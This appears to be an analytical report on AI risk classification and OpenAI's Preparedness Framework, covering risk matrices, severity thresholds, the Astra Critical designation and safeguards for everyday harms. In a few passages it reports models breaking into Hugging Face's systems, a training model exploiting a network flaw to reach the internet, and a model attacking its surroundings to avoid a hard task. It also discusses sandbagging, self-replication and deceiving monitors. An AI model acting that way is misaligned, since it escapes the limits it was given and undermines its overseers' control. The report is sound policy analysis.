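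This means both cases have to be green. The fraud has the lowest severity, despite having the highest likelihood, and the pathogen attack has the lowest likelihood, despite having the highest severity. Anyone who thinks a rare catastrophe deserves a red cell has to give up one of the three requirements or use scales that don't start at zero.

Wide likelihood categories can also hide which of two risks is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 deepfake frauds a year cost $19,000 each, or $1.9 billion in total, and that a pathogen attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 200, its expected damage is $5 billion a year, more than the fraud's, but at 1 in 10,000 it is only $100 million. A matrix whose lowest likelihood level is "less than once a century" gives the attack the same rating in both cases. Cox reports that a typical matrix can correctly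 and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent.

Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The worse infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the real infections in roughly the right order, although risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 shared the low rating. The kind of mistake Cox described appeared only when the team added four hypothetical infections that fitted the trend. Two of these got a medium rating, even though a real virus with several times their risk got a low one.

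Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. That's sensible advice for blood infections, where a health agency can check the ratings against data, but it's less helpful for AI catastrophes, because no record would expose a wrong rating. Krisper would rather drop the matrix and use numerical estimates with explicit ranges of uncertainty. This would work well for fraud, since victims report their losses, but the range for a pathogen attack might be too wide to tell which is worse.

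A matrix has a further disadvantage for everyday harms. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from an international standard on risk assessment that ratings can't be added together, so no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. As well as losing precision within each cell, a matrix therefore can't show the total when a harm consists of many small cases that a company has rated separately.

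### Scoring incidents and hazards

Other schemes begin with harm that has already occurred. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduces one published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under this framework, a harm or potential harm counts as AI harm only if it affects an entity, such as a person or a company, and is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The framework distinguishes tangible harm, which is observable and verifiable, like lost money, from intangible harm, which has no material effect or can't be observed directly.

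CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* also distinguishes actual harm, which it calls an "event", from potential harm, which it calls an "issue". The father's loss of $19,000 is a tangible harm event. The pathogen case is an issue until somebody releases the virus. Even after an outbreak, investigators would have to link the deaths to the model's help, which might be difficult if the terrorist had also used textbooks.

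The framework is deliberately modular, so users can write their own categories and definitions. This makes it easy to adapt, but two organisations that use it can produce figures that don't match.

It also helps to separate actual from potential harm when assigning a severity level. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has used a scale that combines them. Its "severe" level covers cases where a few people died or were gravely injured, cases where this almost happened, and significant political or financial disruption of a region or country, so the label alone doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

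*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates the same database in more detail. A language model reads the reports, assigns each incident to a category in the MIT AI Risk Repository and scores its severity on a scale derived from CSET's work. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists ten types of harm, including physical harm, property damage and financial loss, scored from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The scale originally ran from 0 to 10, but an update shortened it and revised the definitions to remove ambiguities (AI Incident Tracker, 2025).

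Separate scores for each type of harm are an improvement because they keep the father's financial loss visible even though nobody was injured. The tool can also show trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the proportion of incidents in the fraud and scams subdomain rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Submissions to the database are voluntary, so the rise may partly reflect what people choose to report. TIME also noted that researchers hadn't yet fully validated the tool.

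But scores for individual incidents don't measure breadth. If 1,000 fathers lose $19,000 each in separate frauds, the database will contain at most 1,000 modest scores, and far fewer if most of the frauds are never recorded. The pathogen case gets no score for actual harm until an attack takes place. As with the rare plague, decades without a "catastrophic" score would be weak evidence that the risk was small.

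The OECD's terms partly fill this gap because they also cover potential harm. The father's loss is an AI incident. If his bank had stopped the transfer in time, the attempted fraud would have been an AI hazard. A model that could plausibly help someone cause an epidemic is a serious AI hazard, and the epidemic would be an AI disaster.

However, the OECD has three grades of actual harm and only two of potential harm, so a near miss in one hospital could share the label "serious AI hazard" with a model that might help kill a million people. The terms are least precise for potential harm, where people most need precision to separate catastrophes from lesser accidents in advance.

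### Profiles and pathways

A classification can also score risks on many dimensions and still miss the difference between the two cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The table shows the values for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the category that includes the pathogen case.

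| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate misuse or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | A model that succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Harm that humans cause, that AI causes, or both | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent or interactions between several | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascading failures | Linear |
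| Reach | Harm to those involved in the activity or to outsiders as well | Internalized |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

Chin doesn't discuss fraud, but it fits all seven values. A human criminal deliberately uses one capable model, and the harm follows directly. So a profile with seven dimensions separates the two cases no better than the MIT repository's classification by cause. One value is also questionable for the pathogen, because a contagious virus would kill many people who had nothing to do with the attack, which sounds much more like harm to outsiders.

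The paper's pathways are more useful than the profiles because they show that a biological attack and the fraud case call for different safeguards from different people. For a biological attack, Chin starts with a hazard, an AI tool that can help design biological agents. A malicious person uses the tool to design, produce and release one, and people die. Developers can intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, and governments can intervene late by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. A similar pathway for the fraud case would run from the voice-cloning tool to the phone call and the bank transfer, and the bank could interrupt it by holding large payments for a day.

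A pathway still doesn't determine how bad the outcome will be. Chin compares the biological scenario with the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others. That attack also involved growing and releasing a biological agent, but its death toll was far below the "several million fatalities" that the paper gives as an example of a catastrophe. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, so the method can show where to intervene but not which pathway deserves the most money.

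### A severity bar and a separate document

Chin began with a list of catastrophic risks, which excluded fraud from the start. Frontier safety frameworks use the same kind of filter as a matter of policy. A developer sets a severity threshold, decides which kinds of risk could plausibly reach it, and writes special rules only for those. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this with a threshold of "severe harm".

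The pathogen case would easily meet that threshold, but a single deepfake fraud would not, so any rules about fraud would have to go in another document.

A filter has practical advantages over the other designs. The developer doesn't have to work out how many frauds are as bad as one death, and it only has to judge that the pathogen attack is plausible, not estimate its exact probability. It can also reserve its strictest and most expensive safeguards for a short list of risks. Chin reports that companies' frameworks generally test for particular capabilities, and that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

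A separate document for catastrophic risks doesn't cover everyday harms, so someone who reads only that document can't find out whether the developer handles fraud well, badly or not at all. The document also omits risks that fall just short of its threshold, the same way it omits trivial ones.

A filter's numerical bar also makes it look more precise than it is, because developers apply the filter to whole subjects rather than individual outcomes. If a model's cyber capabilities meet the bar because they could endanger power grids, the developer still has to decide whether the special rules also cover the petty fraud they make easier.

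The bar also needs a rule for adding up losses. Ten million frauds at $19,000 each would cost $190 billion, which is close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. These frauds might meet the bar if it applied to the total for a year, but not if it applied to each fraud separately.

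## How does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework decide what counts as severe?

OpenAI has published two versions of the Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and a revision in April 2025. In both, OpenAI chooses which risk areas to include partly by the size of the possible harm. It then grades its models in each area by what they can do, without having to estimate how many people a particular model might kill.

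### The 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered "catastrophic risk", meaning any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The definition included existential risk but did not quantify "many".

OpenAI chose to track four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. It described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and admitted that the list was almost certainly incomplete.

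Each category had four levels, as these two examples show.

| Level | CBRN | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Meaningfully helps existing experts make a known threat | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Helps anyone with basic training make a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one | As persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country |
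| Critical | Helps anyone at all make a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job itself | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The framework focused on catastrophic risk, but its lower levels also covered everyday harm. OpenAI's explanation of medium persuasion risk mentioned typical scams, so the framework would have covered the voice-cloning fraud, though only at a lower level.

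OpenAI originally planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the later score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that score was high or below. OpenAI called these scores "risk" levels, but nearly all the definitions described abilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could lower its score from high to medium, even though its knowledge was unchanged. By 2025, OpenAI considered this method flawed, and that year's version of the framework assesses safeguards separately instead.

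### The severity bar in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". It kept the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars but changed "many individuals" to thousands of people killed or gravely injured. In a footnote, OpenAI defines the term and says it set the bar this high to give the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is the familiar worry that frequent, small problems will draw attention away from rare, large ones when both are on the same list. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions.

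The footnote doesn't specify a time period or a probability. "Thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, so the two minimums equate one death with $100 million. A purely financial harm therefore has to be very large to count. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would fall below the threshold, even though its cost would be three times the total losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024.

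The footnote also leaves unclear whether ten million separate frauds together count as one severe harm. That depends on the other tests a risk has to pass.

### Five criteria for a Tracked Category

A Tracked Category is a capability area that OpenAI measures before each covered release and prepares safeguards for. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta.

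| Criterion | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | At least one plausible scenario in the area would cause severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI |
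| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to stop it once it has begun |

Only one of the five criteria concerns the size of the harm. Version 2 does not show an assessment of biological weapons against these criteria, but its threat model and tests provide most of the information needed for one.

**Plausible.** The path starts with a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who uses a model's help to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's tests divide the work into five stages, from the first idea to the release. Koessler and colleagues proposed splitting a risk estimate across the same five stages. The criterion requires only that such a path exists, so a path would pass whether its chance of ending in an attack was 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

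The risk must be **measurable**. The tests check whether a model gives useful information at each stage, including how to fix problems in the laboratory, and whether it can use tools, such as to order materials online. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated tests measure proxies. A model may do very well on written questions about growing a virus while a novice who follows its advice still fails in the laboratory. OpenAI can therefore also commission "deep dives", such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

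OpenAI counts biological and chemical risks as severe because of the worst scenario, in which an expert develops a new agent as dangerous as those in Class A of the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency. Such agents are deadly and spread easily, and OpenAI estimates that a new one could cause millions of deaths. The category also includes attacks as small as the anthrax letters of 2001, as well as chemical weapons, which OpenAI considers potentially less severe. The company prioritises biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both biological and chemical risks.

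An outcome that was already possible can still count as **net new** if it was previously out of reach "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Governments made biological weapons long before language models existed, but a novice with one would be new in this sense. The wording is broad enough that someone could make almost any AI-assisted crime sound new by pointing to its lower cost.

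The framework requires a risk to be **instantaneous or irremediable**. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so it has to qualify as irremediable. That is easy to argue for a new agent, because OpenAI expects few defences against it, but harder for some known diseases, because doctors already have vaccines or antibiotics for them.

Biology meets all five criteria, mainly because of the new-agent scenario. The ten million frauds probably don't. Their total comes close to the economic threshold, researchers can test how convincing a cloned voice is, and fraud at that volume and cost is arguably new. But the losses build up one phone call at a time, which gives banks time to delay payments and warn customers. The last criterion therefore excludes many everyday harms, however large their total.

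In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes the criteria as a way to identify capabilities that it should prepare for in advance. Preparation matters most where there will be no time to react. A slow harm allows more time, but it is only easier to handle if someone is counting the cases and has the authority to act on the total, and the framework includes neither.

### Severe risks that OpenAI doesn't track

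The framework's beta version included nuclear weapons in its CBRN category. Version 2 demoted them, although few harms would meet the severity threshold so easily. OpenAI explains that the necessary expertise is classified, that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A risk can therefore be as severe as any other and still be left off the list because OpenAI can't test for it.

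Nuclear and radiological weapons are now a Research Category, a group of capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. The others are:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, when a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources;
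- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor the model.

Some of these would do no direct damage but could make OpenAI's tests or safeguards unreliable. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them and to publish summaries where feasible. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying the risks didn't fit the criteria.

### High and Critical

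Version 2 of the framework dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, while a Critical capability creates a new means of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
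| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

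None of these thresholds refers to victims or damage. In biology, a higher level does mean a worse possible outcome, since a new agent could kill far more people than a known one. In cybersecurity, the levels differ mostly in how independently a model works and how well defended its targets are, so a High model used by thousands of criminals could do more damage than a Critical one on an isolated computer. The self-improvement thresholds measure the speed of research. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one between its o1 and o3 models in four weeks, which would hurt nobody directly. The danger is that new capabilities would appear faster than people could check them.

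"Critical" therefore describes a model's level of capability in an area that OpenAI chose because severe harm could occur there. It doesn't represent the same amount of risk in all three categories, and it doesn't predict that severe harm will occur.

OpenAI also changed some thresholds between versions. The beta rated a model critical if it helped anyone at all make a known biological weapon, but version 2 reserves that level for new threats and full automation. Version 2 lowered the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The beta's critical level included finding exploits "across all software projects", which no test could realistically establish, and version 2 requires them only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

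The safeguards depend on the category as well as the level. At High, all three categories require security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model. Models rated High in the biological or cyber category also need safeguards against misuse before release. Before large-scale internal use at OpenAI, models rated High in the cyber category need protection against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

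When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI has to make it safe enough during development as well as at release. In every category, the guideline is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes possible safeguards for the High level in a long appendix but does not define the Critical standard.

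### From test results to a release decision

The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to major changes such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Testers use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may find better techniques later.

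Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group considers all the evidence, not only the test scores, and can conclude that the model has reached either level, that it hasn't, or that more research is needed.

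If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could still happen and the evidence that safeguards would prevent each one. For a biological weapon, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses to help, that monitoring would catch a terrorist in time, or that only trusted people have access. The group then makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

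Likelihood matters mainly at this late stage, when the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no number for "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its clearer structure and for covering misalignment in models that only OpenAI's staff use, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. That seems right, since outsiders could check OpenAI's decisions against a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues propose, but have to trust its judgement of what "sufficiently" means.

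### Astra reaches Critical

Cyber capabilities rose through the levels quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

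On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first model that the company has designated Critical.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to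 give an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software. OpenAI had to judge whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and it chose the more cautious answer. The published evidence doesn't cover deaths or economic damage, because the threshold doesn't require evidence of either.

On the same day, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation designed to tempt models to avoid a hard task by breaking into surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

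Both results are clear improvements, but the framework offers no way to tell whether they are good enough. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of defence, including abuse classifiers and extra monitoring of high-risk users, so readers would need figures for the whole system to know how much risk remains.

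### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and paused parts of it, but it didn't stop development completely.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't yet meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under stricter requirements |
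| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The two-week pause followed an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, though version 2 of the framework uses the word "halt".

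OpenAI could defend itself on two grounds. Until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it may have done that internally before 28 August. Version 2 allows both defences because OpenAI decides when a model has crossed the threshold and writes the standard for ending the halt, so the instruction to halt does little to bind the company. The formal designation came four days after the large run restarted, so the halt seems never to have applied as a separate step.

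In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so.

OpenAI made a more complete stop later in September, this time because of something a model had done rather than a new capability level. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

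### The rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, attributed the urgency of the company's wider safety work to the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research. The changes include new monitoring, which adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

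OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November 2026, so version 2 seems to still be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a post introducing a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements.

OpenAI's later posts suggest what might change. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not make clear whether this was the new Preparedness Framework. By 18 November, according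 to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use and from there to release.

Under rules like these, OpenAI would have to show that every frontier training run was safe, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. That would remove one weakness seen in the Astra episode, when the strictest rule depended on when a finding was made.

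OpenAI has also proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Such a scale would be even less closely tied to severity than High and Critical are, since it wouldn't refer to any particular harm.

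### Does the framework cover too little?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared version 2 of the framework with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They analysed the document using affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or difficult. In their terms, a policy can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and only a demand is impossible to work around.

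They found that the framework requests evaluation of some risks in 3 of the 24 subdomains:

- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm;
- AI systems with dangerous capabilities;
- governance failure, because self-improving AI could outpace human oversight.

The Preparedness Framework requests research on some risks in three more subdomains and merely allows OpenAI to evaluate the remaining 18, which include discrimination, false information and fraud.

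The count is correct under the paper's mapping, but it isn't good evidence that the framework is too narrow. OpenAI designed the framework to filter for severe harm, so it should leave out most subjects on a list that also includes toxic content and student plagiarism. The repository has no severity ratings, so it can't be used to tell which of the other 21 subdomains could lead to thousands of deaths. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework.

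Their objection to the criteria is much stronger. A harm can be severe without being measurable, new or sudden. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to evaluate whether its models could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, and for nuclear weapons it requires only research. The criteria are a reasonable way to decide where testing will be useful, but OpenAI also uses them to decide which severe risks get thresholds and required safeguards.

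OpenAI released o1 with medium ratings for persuasion and for biological and chemical threats. In the beta framework, medium persuasion was about as convincing as ordinary human writing, and medium CBRN capability helped people who were already experts. The finding that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm therefore overstates what "medium" meant. Still, version 2 has no special safeguards for a model that helps an expert make a known biological weapon, as long as it doesn't help novices or enable anything new.

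Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires nothing, because it is voluntary and OpenAI's leaders can bypass it. By that standard, hardly any company policy could require anything. The finding is a sound argument for outside regulation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's framework is weaker than its competitors'.

### Who can overrule the advisers?

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject their recommendations and can make decisions without them. OpenAI says this is so that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying its advice. That would justify a deadline for advice, but it doesn't explain why a chief executive should be able to release a model that the group considers unsafe.

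The board checks that power through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the committee's independence because, they write, the chief executive helps to lead it. They cite the 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who its members were when the paper appeared in September 2025. Their other concern applies whoever the members are. The board can intervene, but a release that goes against the group's advice doesn't need its approval.

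This problem dates from the beta, which already gave leadership the final say, but version 2 weakened some of the checks around it. OpenAI (2023) promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its evaluations, and recommended safety drills at least once a year. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible", and it has given drills a lower priority.

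### What happens when a rival is less careful?

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a dangerous model elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve.

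Suppose a rival's model blocks half of all dangerous requests about biology and an equally capable OpenAI model blocks 90 percent. A terrorist would probably use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter refusals might prevent few attacks. If OpenAI then blocked only 55 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but terrorists would have a second model to turn to if the rival later improved its safeguards. If every developer had the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the least careful one.

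Coggins and colleagues see the clause as evidence that competition will lower safety standards without outside regulation. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, and the duty to announce a change would at least let others object. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Its advisers also consider other companies' models whenever they assess safeguards, so a rival's carelessness can influence a decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause.

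Outside assessors could make such judgements easier to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, source code and training data. Apollo Research, for example, will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. As ITPro describes them, none of the assignments covers which risks OpenAI tracks or whether it should release a particular model.

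## How does OpenAI handle harms below that bar?

The Preparedness Framework's severity bar excludes most of the harm ChatGPT could do in everyday use, such as helping with a scam or agreeing with someone's delusions. OpenAI notes beside its definition of severe harm that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. That work consists mainly of a document about how its models should behave, rules for users, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI publishes a lot about all four, but it hasn't specified what result on any of them would stop a release.

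### The Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. One goal of the October 2025 version was to prevent serious harm to users or others. It set no minimum number of victims, so a reply that endangers one person can violate the Spec even though the Preparedness Framework wouldn't cover it. Another goal was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which gives the company its own reason to care about small harms that end up in court.

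OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, which CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A "chain of command" determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users steer the model within the limits set by both. A criminal who wants a script for the voice-cloning call is only a user, so his instructions can't override OpenAI's limits on harm.

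The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the strictest rules unchanged. One principle, about controlling side effects, moved from the top level to a level where users can override it, though this may make little practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This is a weakness for everyday harms, which are often hard cases. For example, a lonely person may get comfort from a chatbot for months before it gradually starts to replace friends, with no single reply that marks the change.

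The Spec also can't serve as a condition for release, because OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. It describes what the company is aiming for, and models already in use may break some of its rules.

### Usage policies and monitoring

OpenAI's usage policies forbid some uses of its services, such as political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI enforces these policies by monitoring use with automated classifiers and human reviewers. For the voice models that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, the system checks both sides of a conversation as it unfolds, according to the company's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). It can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text or end the call.

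Monitoring requires thresholds too, and one of them is now at issue in several lawsuits. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a user's account over violent content but didn't tell the police, because it judged that the conversations didn't show an imminent and credible risk. The user returned to ChatGPT with a second account and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in April regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities.

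This threshold concerns how likely and how soon an attack is, whereas the Preparedness Framework's bar concerns how many people could be hurt. A lower threshold would have produced a warning in this case, but the police would also have received more reports about people who were only angry or writing fiction. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so wrongly reporting even one in 100,000 of them each week would produce about 8,000 false reports.

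### Baseline safety evaluations

Baseline safety evaluations are OpenAI's routine tests for disallowed output. Testers give a model prompts on subjects such as hate, personal data, sexual content and self-harm, and a second language model grades each reply against OpenAI's policies. The score, which has a maximum of 1, is the share of replies that the grader doesn't mark as unsafe.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that one user in five gets an unsafe reply.

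Choosing prompts this way also exaggerates how much new models have improved. Suppose two models each give bad replies to 10 percent of all prompts, but to mostly different ones. If the testers collect only prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores zero, while the new one might score 0.90 even though it is no safer overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since its older models often scored well above zero, but the choice of prompts may still account for part of any improvement.

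OpenAI doesn't give a pass mark, so readers can't tell how large a decline would be too large. The 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on extremism (0.925, down from 0.933). It also gave invented answers slightly more often on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (52 percent, up from 49). OpenAI published these results on 27 October, more than three weeks later. Releasing the update was probably the right decision, because the declines were small and the model did much better on mental health.

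| Instrument | Who decides | What OpenAI publishes | Can a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Advisers recommend, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision | Test results and reasons for major releases, with some redactions | Yes, if a model reaches High and its safeguards aren't sufficient |
| Model Spec | OpenAI writes it and takes comments from the public | The full text and a log of changes | No stated rule, and current models fall short of it |
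| Usage policies | OpenAI writes and enforces them | The rules, and some reports on misuse | No, they apply to users |
| Baseline safety evaluations | The system cards discussed here don't name a decision-maker | Scores by subject | No published pass mark |
| Monitoring of use | OpenAI's staff and automated systems | Occasional estimates | No, it works mainly after release, but OpenAI can end a call or close an account |

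According to the GPT-Live card, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch and formally determined that neither new model, working alone, could plausibly be High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI also reported and commented on the baseline test scores in the card, but included no similar finding that they were good enough.

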